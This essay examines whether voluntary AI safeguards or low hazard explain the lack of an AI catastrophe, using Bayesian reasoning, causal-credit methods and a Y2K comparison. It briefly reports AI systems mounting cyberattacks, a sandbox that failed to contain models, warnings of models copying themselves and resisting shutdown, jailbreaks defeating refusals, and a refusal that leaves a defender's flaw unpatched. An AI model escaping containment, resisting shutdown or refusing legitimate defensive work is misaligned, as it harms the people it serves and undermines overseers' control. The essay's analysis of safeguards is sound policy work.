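# Do voluntary safeguards explain the absence of an AI catastrophe? The preparedness paradox and the case for binding limits

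## Two readings of a record without catastrophe

The preparedness paradox is a mistake people make when they judge a danger after the fact. Successful prevention leaves little visible harm, so they conclude that the danger was small and the prevention unnecessary. The usual example is a pandemic plan. If health officials find an outbreak early and contain it, few people die, the economy carries on, and there is no clear evidence that the plan was worth its cost.

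The same difficulty arises with artificial intelligence (AI). No AI system has yet caused or enabled a catastrophe, meaning mass death or comparable damage. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has proposed a US bill that sets the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. There have been serious incidents, however. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* recounts cyberattacks that AI systems from several laboratories mounted on outside organisations. Some commentators infer from the absence of catastrophe that the danger was small and that legal limits on developers are unnecessary. Others think the developers' own precautions are working and want the law to require them.

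### The paradox and its neighbours

The phrase "preparedness paradox" is older than its present meaning. In July 1949 the American general Omar Bradley told a congressional subcommittee that military planners faced a "preparedness paradox" because the country needed an army ready for its missions, but paying for one every year could bankrupt it. In 2017 the consultancy Roland Berger applied the phrase to aerospace and defence executives who felt ready for geopolitical shifts, which they could not influence, but unready for changes in technology, which they could. The present meaning became common with COVID-19, when the success of restrictions threatened to make them look pointless.

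During the pandemic many people called the preparedness paradox the "prevention paradox", which is a different idea. Geoffrey Rose, an epidemiologist, described the prevention paradox in 1981. He observed that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them. For example, the risk of having a child with Down syndrome rises with the mother's age, but younger mothers have most of the children with the condition because they have most of the children. Rose's point is about which people account for most cases, and it holds whether or not anyone has prevented anything.

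The self-defeating prophecy is more closely related to the preparedness paradox. It is a forecast that leads people to prevent what it predicts, as when Jonah announced the destruction of Nineveh, the inhabitants repented, and the city survived. The term describes how the good outcome came about, while the preparedness paradox describes the wrong lesson people draw from it. An epidemic forecast can involve both if people stay home because of it, the predicted deaths do not occur, and the public concludes that the forecaster was not credible.

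The mistake has political consequences, since prevention earns little gratitude. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which estimated that adequate pandemic preparedness would cost $1–2 per person per year in most countries. Governments did not act on most such advice, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the root cause is that voters reward spending on relief but ignore spending on preparation. People who fear AI often have a similar worry. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of claims, attributes to six speakers the view that complacency and denial delay safety work, partly because there has been no past catastrophe.

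None of this shows that any particular precaution worked, because the record would be equally free of catastrophe if the danger were imaginary and the precaution useless.

### Four safeguards

In refusal training, developers reinforce answers that decline dangerous requests, such as a request for help with a nerve agent, so that the model learns to refuse them. The training is meant to prevent misuse, especially by people who intend to do damage but lack the knowledge.

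Monitoring covers what users do with a deployed model. Automated classifiers score requests and answers for signs of danger and block some of them, while human investigators follow up on suspicious accounts and ban them. Monitoring defends against people who get past the model's refusals and against projects whose individual requests look harmless. For example, Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* notes that Anthropic has said it disrupted attempts to use Claude for biological weapons research and for missile software.

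Staged release gives a model to a few users first and widens access as evidence of safety accumulates, so that dangers the developer did not foresee can come to light while few people have the model. OpenAI drew wide attention to the practice in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator?*, OpenAI had hoped for a debate on risks, but argument over the press coverage crowded it out.

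Agent permissions set which tools, networks, files and accounts an agent (a model acting on its own) is allowed to access. Developers often confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no route to the open internet. They do this to contain damage that the model itself causes through error, faulty training or an outsider's manipulation.

These measures work in different places and can fail separately. Business Standard's *The canary in the AI coal mine* describes a test in which OpenAI's researchers had disabled many of their models' behavioural guardrails and relied on the sandbox to keep the models off the internet, but the sandbox failed. Most of the measures also do not cover open-weight models, whose developers have published their parameters. Anyone can run such a model on a private computer, where the developer cannot monitor its use and a skilled user can train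 the refusals away. A clean record therefore cannot be credited to "the safeguards" as a group.

### Voluntary and binding

A safeguard is voluntary when a developer adopts it by choice and may drop it without breaking a law. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) counts twelve companies that published safety frameworks of this kind in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that, since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Companies can also make voluntary promises together, as AI executives did at the White House in September 2026 when they agreed to internal controls, outside audits and broader board oversight. Lawyers call such arrangements "soft law", which the legal scholar Aram Gavoor defines as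 norms that an industry broadly accepts but that "are not directly enforced by the state" (quoted in Lind, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, 2026).

A binding limit is a legal or treaty duty on developers, backed by a penalty or by a power to stop a model. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations on 18 November 2026 that would create several such limits. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing, and gain the authority to order a model shut down immediately in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

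Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic itself plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The voluntary wait may be shorter because a company that waits alone loses time to its rivals.

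The distinction works in much the same way between countries, with an extra step. Governments can sign a declaration of principles and later ignore it without breaching any legal duty. A treaty creates legal duties for states, and each state must then use its own law to bind the companies on its territory. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the major powers' construction of warships after the First World War, is an early example of a binding limit on a dangerous technology. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* traces the treaty to a popular fear that new weapons would end civilisation.

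### "The danger was small"

On the first reading, no catastrophe has occurred because one was never likely, and binding limits would impose heavy costs to prevent very little. A commentary in Fortune (2024) said that AI "appears to be tremendously safe" and that the best policy might be to invest in it aggressively. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces. His evidence was mostly that the leading models were clustering at similar scores and overtaking one another, whereas pessimists had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Fortune (2025) reported his wider conclusion that the predicted slide into an uncontrollable superintelligence had not happened. A year later he mocked Amodei's plans as a "DMV for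 AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, as Kahn reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026).

The argument continued after the incidents of summer 2026. In Townhall's *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026), the columnist Jared Whitley responded to Amodei's warning that models might soon copy themselves across the internet and resist shutdown. Whitley wrote that this "doesn't really appear to be happening", compared the mood to the Y2K computer scare, and concluded that new rules may be unnecessary. He also claimed that developers programme AI with no ethical constraints of any kind. Refusal training is such a constraint, and because Whitley overlooks it, he cannot consider whether it contributed to the absence of a catastrophe.

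In R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, an op-ed of September 2026, Marc Hyden lists earlier doomsdays that failed to arrive, but he also praises AI companies for employing safety experts and catching attempts at misuse. He concludes that the companies should regulate themselves. He quotes President Trump, who went further and called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax". Failed predictions about other dangers are weak evidence about this one. Palladium's essay, which catalogues a century of failed predictions, acknowledges that each has its own reasoning and needs its own evaluation.

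More careful sceptics make narrower claims. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) re-examines each step of the argument from self-improving machines to human extinction. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions, but also that governments badly underinvest in protection against catastrophes that AI could make worse. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) attributes the recent incidents largely to flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can mitigate, but still urges Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment (a model acting against the intentions of its makers or users) in commercial models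 "subject to reasonable safeguards". Because that finding covers only models with safeguards, it doesn't show how the same models would behave without them.

### "The safeguards work"

The most prominent statement of the opposing view is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed probability of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends, he writes, on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can inspect its workings, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back. He argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small" (quoted in Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

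Even if safeguards work well, Amodei argues, laws are still needed because a voluntary system is only as good as its least careful member. InfoCom reports that he welcomes the White House agreement but says a single company backing away from its commitments is enough to endanger the public. He therefore calls for mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe models. The editorial in Financial Express adds the economic argument that, under common rules, a developer that delays a risky model no longer gives its rivals an advantage.

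This reading also has a gap. Even if risk depends on safeguards, they may not be the reason for the clean record, though Amodei's argument needs only the claim that risk depends on them. Other supporters of binding limits do not argue from the success of safeguards. The case for Newsom's recommendations rests on dozens of recent incidents and the expectation of worse. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* is sceptical of the extinction scenarios but favours regulation because misuse short of extinction is already happening. Representative Greg Casar thinks safeguards will not be enough for the most powerful systems and wants to ban those systems, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Critics such as Sacks argue that leading companies stand to gain from rules that burden smaller competitors. That is a reason to check Amodei's evidence closely,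 though his claim could still be true.

### Luck and weak models

Both readings leave out luck. On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Cuthbertson (2025), who opens *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety* with that night, calls it the closest the world has come to armageddon. No nuclear war followed, even though the warning system had failed, so the absence of a catastrophe is consistent with serious danger. A few years without an AI catastrophe could also be luck.

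The other omission is that models may until recently have been too weak to cause a catastrophe, with or without safeguards. GPT-2 is the clearest case. OpenAI withheld the full model as a precaution. Five years later, the programmer Simon Willison observed in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could train its equivalent for about $20 and that far larger models were openly available. Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI when it withheld the model and later joined Anthropic, concluded that people who understand the technology may foresee the right dangers but still be poor at predicting when they will arrive.

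Amodei's account of the pace of progress lends this some support. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In June 2026 he still placed biological risks and "serious AI autonomy risks" in the near future, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If he was right, the absence of a catastrophe before then is weak evidence that safeguards worked, or that none were needed.

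*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three factors that these explanations conflate: what an autonomous system can do, what its operators permit it to do, and how weak the surrounding safeguards are. It does not turn them into a probability. Limited capability could keep the record free of catastrophe however weak the safeguards were. Such a record would be poor grounds for confidence about the next, more capable model.

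The rival explanations disagree about the intrinsic hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe if the safeguards were absent. Nobody can determine that chance just from a history in which developers were using most of those safeguards. It requires a counterfactual comparison with a world that lacks one safeguard but is otherwise the same, and refusal training, monitoring, staged release and agent permissions each need a separate comparison.

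## What probability and causal theory say about a clean record

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising beliefs when evidence arrives. It multiplies the starting probability of each explanation (the prior) by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true (the likelihood), then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it was more likely under the first. A clean record was likely if the intrinsic hazard was low, and also if the hazard was high and the safeguards worked, so it does little to distinguish the two explanations.

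### Three explanations of four clean years

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk. Suppose developers have used safeguards for four years, roughly the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT, and no catastrophe has occurred. Three candidate explanations each start with a probability of one third.

| Explanation | Yearly risk without safeguards | Yearly risk with safeguards | Chance of four clean years | Probability after four clean years |
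|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low hazard | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.6% | 41.5% |
| Safeguards work | 20% | 0.2% | 99.2% | 41.4% |
| Luck | 20% | 20% | 41.0% | 17.1% |

If the safeguards work, the chance of one clean year is 0.998, and the chance of four in a row is 0.998⁴, or 99.2%. Because the priors are equal, each posterior is that explanation's likelihood divided by the sum of all three:

P(safeguards work | clean record) = 0.992 / (0.996 + 0.992 + 0.410) ≈ 0.414

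The luck explanation becomes about half as likely, because a yearly risk of 20% would have produced a catastrophe within four years 59% of the time. Low hazard and working safeguards remain almost equally likely, with the odds shifting from 1:1 to 1.004:1 in favour of low hazard. At that rate, it would take about 690 clean years for low hazard to become twice as likely as working safeguards.

Next year's expected risk, averaged over the three explanations, is about 3.5% if developers keep their safeguards and 11.7% if they drop them. The difference comes entirely from the possibility that the safeguards work, which the record can neither confirm nor rule out.

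Different priors change the estimated risk without safeguards far more than the estimated risk with them. Suppose a sceptic starts with 90% on low hazard and 5% on each alternative. After four clean years, the sceptic expects a risk next year of 0.5% with safeguards and 1.5% without. Someone who starts with 90% on working safeguards and 5% on each alternative expects 0.6% with them and 19% without. The two almost agree about the risk with safeguards, and both can claim that the record supports them, but they disagree about the risk without safeguards, which neither has observed.

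By these numbers, ten clean years would not be a reason to drop the safeguards. Starting again from equal priors, the probability that the record was luck falls to about 5% after ten clean years. The next year's risk falls to 1.2% with safeguards but is still 10.5% without them. The estimated benefit of keeping the safeguards grows slightly, from 8.2 to 9.3 percentage points, because they are useless if the record was luck, and that has become less likely.

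### How high the risk could still be

Those results depend on the priors. Statisticians can also put an upper limit on a risk without choosing a prior, and doctors use the method when a treatment has not yet harmed anyone. The "rule of three" puts the upper 95% limit on the probability of failure in each trial at about 3/n when n independent trials have produced no failure. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed the formula in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995).

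The limit is the highest probability p at which a clean run would still have at least a 5% chance. The chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. Eypasch and colleagues restrict the 3/n shortcut to series of more than 30 trials. For four years (n = 4), it would give 75%, whereas the exact formula gives about 53%.

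If the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe were 53%, four clean years in a row would still occur one time in twenty, so 53% is the 95% upper confidence limit after four clean years. Bringing that limit below 20% would take 14 clean years, and bringing it below 0.2% would take about 1,500.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk, which can be much higher than an estimate of the risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, illustrate the difference with contrast agents, which radiologists give to patients before a scan. In their example, the old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the limit for the new agent at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. Using the same 167 patients and a prior centred on the old agent's rate, Winkler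 and colleagues estimated the new agent's risk at 0.022%.

They also show that priors which statisticians treat as neutral give quite different estimates of risk when the event has never occurred. After four clean years, a uniform prior gives an expected yearly risk of 17%, and the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 10%. An analyst who presents either figure as objective relies on an assumption that no one can check against the record.

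A pessimistic assumption about a test's error rate can also lead to an overly optimistic conclusion. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 5.3% with the best estimate of the test's false-positive rate, but only 1.8% with the rule-of-three limit, which assumes a higher rate.

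Analysts could make the same mistake with AI safeguards. The benefit of a safeguard is the risk without it minus the risk with it. If the true yearly risks were 20% without the safeguard and 0.2% with it, an analyst who cautiously estimated the second at 15% would credit the safeguard with a reduction of 5 points instead of nearly 20. Combining rule-of-three probabilities compounds the pessimism beyond the intended 5%, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. Adding separate upper limits for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks would therefore overstate the limit on all three together.

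### Old years and new models

All these calculations treat the years as repeated trials of the same thing. But developers have replaced their models several times since 2022, and the systems in the early years were weaker.

Suppose that safeguards had no effect and that the yearly risk rose fourfold each year as models improved, from 0.1% to 0.4%, 1.6% and 6.4%. The chance of four clean years would be 92%, and the risk in the fifth year would be 26%. If this hypothesis replaces luck in the earlier example, it still has a probability of about 32% after four clean years. Next year's expected risk, even with safeguards in place, is then 8.2% rather than 3.5%.

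*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) addresses this problem for a self-driving car that operates in one city through seasons with different amounts of rain, darkness, glare and traffic. To apply a safe record from one season to another, the assessor adopts a "no-worse-than" assumption that the new conditions are at least as safe as the old. For AI, the equivalent assumption would be that each new model is at least as safe as its predecessor. Better refusal training supports that assumption, but greater capability counts against it, and the predecessor's record does not show which effect is larger.

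Engineers can also tie the pace of deployment to the evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which staged deployment limits the early risk while safe operation adds to the evidence. Staged release of an AI model works similarly. A trial of a few months with a few users can expose common faults, but it is weak evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in many years of wide use.

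*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) rejects projecting a trend in minor failures to assess self-driving cars, where the usual measure is how often a human driver has to take over. Projecting from a falling number of minor AI incidents would have a similar weakness. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that a system can have excellent average results and still produce a handful of extreme errors. It also argues that a safety claim should require stronger evidence when the outcome it rules out is more severe.

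A record of operation is not enough on its own to support very demanding claims. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) concludes that road tests must be combined with evidence strong enough to justify very strong prior beliefs. Some of that evidence could come from a safety subsystem that does not depend on the car's machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Among AI safeguards, restrictions on an agent's network access are closest to such a subsystem, because an engineer can inspect a firewall rule more easily than a trained tendency to refuse.

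The weakness of old evidence also affects treaties. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines when parties to an agreement limiting AI development should relax it. He wants the condition for relaxing it to reflect the true level of risk and to be easy to verify, but notes that these aims generally conflict. "Five years without a catastrophe" would be easy to verify, but a record made under limits is poor evidence about the risk without them. Finke also considers asking a council of experts to compare the likelihood of catastrophe with and without the agreement. That is the right comparison, although he warns that governments might not accept the council's judgement.

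### Gambles that came off

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) argues that a good outcome does not prove the decision behind it was sound, though people often treat it as proof. His example is the first nuclear test, which the Manhattan Project carried out in July 1945. It was not certain beforehand that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists studied the problem and found ignition very unlikely, but they called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked experimental support. The people who decided to go ahead with the test did not know what physicists know now, that ignition was impossible.

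Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 release of GPT-4. In its technical report, OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for more research into the risk, but it released the model anyway. In both cases the outcome was harmless. Häggström holds that the developer must show before release that the risk is small, and that a harmless outcome afterwards does not meet this requirement.

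Philosophers of law debate a closely related problem called outcome luck. As *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck* explains, some hold that luck in how things turn out is irrelevant to blame, so an attempted crime is as blameworthy as a completed one. The wider debate remains unresolved. Häggström's argument does not require a general theory of blame, because it concerns what a decision-maker had reason to believe at the time.

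An outcome can still change an estimate of the odds. Someone who put the risk at 20% for each release should lower that figure after several harmless ones, just as the probability of luck halved in the example above. But a harmless model gives little assurance about a more capable successor, as one harmless nuclear explosion gave little assurance about much larger ones.

Developers' pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities have the same limitation. Writing in August 2025, a year before the incidents of summer 2026, Häggström grants that these tests seem to have worked, in that no deployed model had caused a society-scale disaster. But he attributes this mostly to the models not yet being capable enough to seriously challenge the tests.

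Small risks also add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of human extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. At 2% per release, the cumulative chance of extinction would pass 50% at the 35th release, so a clean record would still be the more likely result after 34.

### What a safeguard changed

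A safeguard's counterfactual effect is the difference it makes, all else being the same. Nobody can observe a single case both with and without the safeguard, but researchers can estimate the average effect by running many comparable trials, some with it and some without. If 95% of the guarded trials end harmlessly but only 20% of the unguarded ones do, the estimated average effect is 75 percentage points.

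That figure covers all the trials. Credit concerns only the guarded trials that ended well, some of which would have ended well anyway. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both in fact occurred. Courts apply a similar test when a plaintiff has to show that an injury would not have happened but for the defendant's action. Here the cause is the safeguard and the outcome is a harmless ending. Under two assumptions, the calculation is:

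Probability of necessity = (0.95 − 0.20) / 0.95 ≈ 0.79

Of 1,000 guarded trials, 950 end harmlessly. About 200 of those would have ended harmlessly without the safeguard, so the safeguard accounts for the other 750, or 79% of the harmless trials.

One assumption is no confounding, which means that no third factor influences both the use of the safeguard and the outcome. An experimenter can ensure this by assigning the safeguard at random. Outside experiments, a developer may put its strongest safeguards on its most dangerous models, which could make the safeguards look useless in a simple comparison. If careful companies attract less dangerous customers, the same comparison could make their safeguards look more effective than they are.

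The other assumption is monotonicity, which means that the safeguard never turns a harmless trial into a harmful one. This assumption would fail if, for example, a model refused to help a defender repair a security flaw and an attacker then exploited the flaw. Tian and Pearl show that without monotonicity the same calculation gives a lower limit. The upper limit in this example is 84%, because at most 800 of the 1,000 trials would have ended badly without the safeguard, and 800 is 84% of 950.

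A legislature considering whether to impose a safeguard on developers who lack it may find the probability of sufficiency more useful. This is the chance that adding a cause would have produced the outcome in a case where both were absent. Under the same assumptions, it is 0.75/0.80, so the safeguard would have prevented harm in about 94% of the trials where harm occurred without it.

If the safeguards explanation is true, four clean years had a 99.2% chance with safeguards and would have had a 41% chance without them. The probability of necessity, meaning the probability that safeguards were necessary for the clean record, is then (0.992 − 0.410)/0.992, or 59%. But the explanation has only a 41.4% probability of being true, so the overall probability that safeguards were necessary is 24%. A person can therefore think it quite likely that safeguards work and still doubt that they are why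 nothing has happened so far.

### Credit among several layers

When developers combine safeguards, as they usually do, asking what would have happened without each one gives odd results. Suppose people make 1,000 dangerous requests to a model protected by refusal training and a classifier. Each layer stops 90% of the requests that reach it, and the two fail independently. All 1,000 requests succeed with neither layer, 100 succeed with one, and 10 succeed with both.

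Together the layers avert 990 successes. If the developer removes either one, successes rise from 10 to 100, so each layer appears to contribute only 90. The two contributions add up to 180, which leaves 810 averted successes credited to neither layer.

The Shapley value is a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result. It is the average of what each layer contributes across every order in which the layers could be added. Each layer averts 900 successes if added first and 90 if added second, so each is credited with 495, and the shares sum to 990.

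The right figure depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to drop the classifier but keep refusal training should use 90. If users have found a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals) that defeats refusal training entirely, the figure for the classifier is 900. A legislature choosing between requiring both layers and requiring neither should use 990. The equal split of 495 does not predict the result of any of these choices, though it may be a fair way to share praise or a budget. An official who saw that removing either layer alone changed little could conclude that each was dispensable and end up removing both.

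Independence is a strong assumption. Safety engineers have often pictured layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese, with accidents getting through only where the holes line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that this model assumes random failure and that safety science has moved beyond it. Attackers, however, look for the holes deliberately. If the same 100 requests defeated both layers, the two together would prevent only 900 successes, and 100 requests would get through instead of 10. Removing either layer alone would then change nothing, so tests that removed one at a time would make both look worthless.

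The same paper ranks designs that eliminate a hazard above layers that control it. For example, a developer might leave dangerous biological material out of a model's training data. If the model then proved harmless without refusal training or classifiers, an observer could wrongly conclude that the danger had always been small, when leaving out the material had reduced it. An estimate of intrinsic hazard therefore has to specify which safeguards are assumed to be absent.

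### The rock that keeps tigers away

In an episode of *The Simpsons*, Lisa tells her father that a rock keeps tigers away because there are no tigers around. Critics of AI safeguards can say that the same reasoning underlies the claim that the safeguards worked. If a catastrophe happens, the world needed more safeguards, and if none happens, the safeguards succeeded. The claim is uninformative because it fits every possible outcome.

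The complaint is fair if the clean record is the only evidence, but a buyer could test the rock by taking it somewhere with tigers or leaving it at home. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar test of two software agents in a simple maze. A reward lay at the end of the left or right arm, and the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the reward's side. Both agents found the reward about 99% of the time. The researchers then varied the reward's position independently of the floor. One agent still found it 99.6% of the time, while the other dropped to about 50% because it had learned to follow the floor. Their earlier records were almost identical, and only this intervention revealed that they had succeeded for different reasons.

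The explanations of the clean record also lead to different expectations once people look beyond the absence of catastrophe:

| Observation | If the hazard is low | If the safeguards work | If it was luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers switch off a safeguard in a contained test | Little changes, and the model enables little serious harm | Dangerous help or behaviour becomes much more common | The model is dangerous with the safeguard and without it |
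| Similar models or periods have unequal safeguards | Serious harm is rare in all of them | Harm is greater where safeguards are weaker | Serious close calls are about equally common in all of them |
| Investigators examine monitoring logs | Few capable people attempt serious misuse | Capable people try, and the safeguards stop them | Capable people get through and fail for other reasons |
| Investigators examine near misses | They are few and could not have become much worse | They cluster where a safeguard was missing or had failed | They also occur where every safeguard was in place |

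Observations like these can be much stronger evidence than additional clean years. Suppose an experiment gives a result that is ten times as likely if the safeguards work as it is if the hazard is low. With the illustrative risks used earlier, it would take about 2,300 clean years to cancel that result. Experiments on real safeguards and comparisons with open-weight models can supply this kind of evidence.

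*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) proposes that investigators study "downward counterfactuals", the worse outcomes that an incident could plausibly have had. An incident that caused little harm can then still count as evidence of danger. The method depends on a judgement of what was plausible, and an investigator with too loose a standard could treat any software fault as a near catastrophe. Aliman and colleagues caution that some incidents go unreported or unnoticed.

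Supporters of safeguards can still make their claim impossible to disprove by interpreting every result in its favour. They may say that many blocked attempts in the logs mean the safeguards are catching criminals, and that few mean the safeguards are deterring them. Sceptics can do the same by treating each incident as an ordinary engineering fault and each quiet month as proof that there was no danger. Both sides can avoid this by stating before a test which result would count against them.

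The objection is partly right. Researchers can measure dangerous answers, blocked requests and escapes from a sandbox, but they cannot run trials that end in a real catastrophe. Anyone who credits safeguards with preventing a catastrophe therefore has to infer that measures which reduce smaller harms also reduce the largest ones. A sceptic may reject that inference, but then cannot use the rarity of smaller harms as evidence that the largest are unlikely.

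## How prevention was credited in earlier cases, from Y2K to chemical pollution

Long before AI, people argued about whether prevention deserved credit, and some of the older cases have decades of evidence. Researchers compared places that prepared with places that did not, simulated a world without the precaution, or followed companies that had and had not joined a voluntary programme. Some of these methods were much better than others at showing whether prevention had worked or the danger had been small.

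### Y2K: countries and firms that did little

The year 2000 (Y2K) problem arose because many computer programs stored a year as two digits and could not tell 2000 from 1900. Governments and companies feared that power, banking and transport systems would fail together on 1 January 2000, and spent years checking and repairing software. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, puts the worldwide cost at $300–500 billion, but warns that the evidence for this figure is poor. The date passed with few serious failures.

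The Australian economist John Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, concludes that most of the money spent on Y2K preparation was wasted. His main evidence is a comparison with places that prepared little. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Italian organisations concentrated on critical systems. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. No wave of failures followed in those countries. Quiggin (2005) adds that small firms and schools that had not dealt with the problem had few or no difficulties when they reopened in January.

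Defenders of the repairs dispute the comparison. An article in The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it broke down. Quiggin accepts that this might hold for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He also points out that the oldest software was supposed to be the most vulnerable, so countries with many outdated computers should have fared worst.

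Thomas replies that other people's work protected the late starters. Suppliers corrected products they sold worldwide, and programmers developed tools that cut the cost of repairs from $1–2 per line of code in 1996 to a few pennies. The unprepared countries were a poor control group because they had received part of the protection. Quiggin objects that this does not fit the official account, in which every organisation had to check large numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia should not have waited and benefited too. Waiting might have been cheaper for Australia, but if every country had waited, nobody would have developed the tools.

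Italy had also done more than its critics supposed. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* explains that a widely quoted figure of £1.6 million covered only the running costs of Italy's co-ordination office. Thomas reproduces estimates that the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body under United Nations auspices, published in February 2000. The centre divided each country's spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, as a rough allowance for how much digital equipment it had:

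| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 | Spending per telephone line |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | $38 |

By this measure, Italy spent half as much as the United States. The comparison may suggest that the extra American spending achieved little, but it cannot show what would have happened with no repairs at all.

The research firm IDC made a similar comparison but reached a milder conclusion than Quiggin. It used Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam to judge how richer countries would have fared with less preparation, and it estimated worldwide overspending at $66–76 billion, according to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers*. That would be between 13% and 25% of the total cost, based on Thomas's range.

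The US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion said that firms seldom report faults they can fix quickly. In surveys before the date change, more than 70% of companies said they had already experienced Y2K glitches, and the public knew about almost none of them. Quiggin infers that most small firms successfully followed a policy of "fix on failure", waiting for a fault and then repairing it. He would have used that policy for most systems and made advance repairs only to the few that had to run without interruption. The policy makes sense only when a failure does little damage and can be reversed, so it offers little help against a catastrophe.

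### Moving the clock forward

Engineers could test more directly whether unrepaired systems would fail by setting their clocks forward. Thomas reports that in 1997 Chrysler turned the clocks at one of its assembly plants to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and nobody could get in or out, and the system that recorded working hours stopped. When a Swedish nuclear utility ran the same test in 1998, the computers did not recognise the date and shut the reactor down.

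The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates. About three of those, or 4%, had problems with the year 2000. Kraft regarded every controller as critical because a fault could force the company to stop a production line or destroy food.

The engineers changed only the date, so these tests come close to the counterfactual comparison that AI's clean record lacks. They show that some systems would have failed and that most of Kraft's would not have. The damage to a whole economy would have depended on how far each failure spread, which no test of a single factory could measure. Thomas, who led Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte, concedes that computer systems were less tightly linked than people had feared and that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat.

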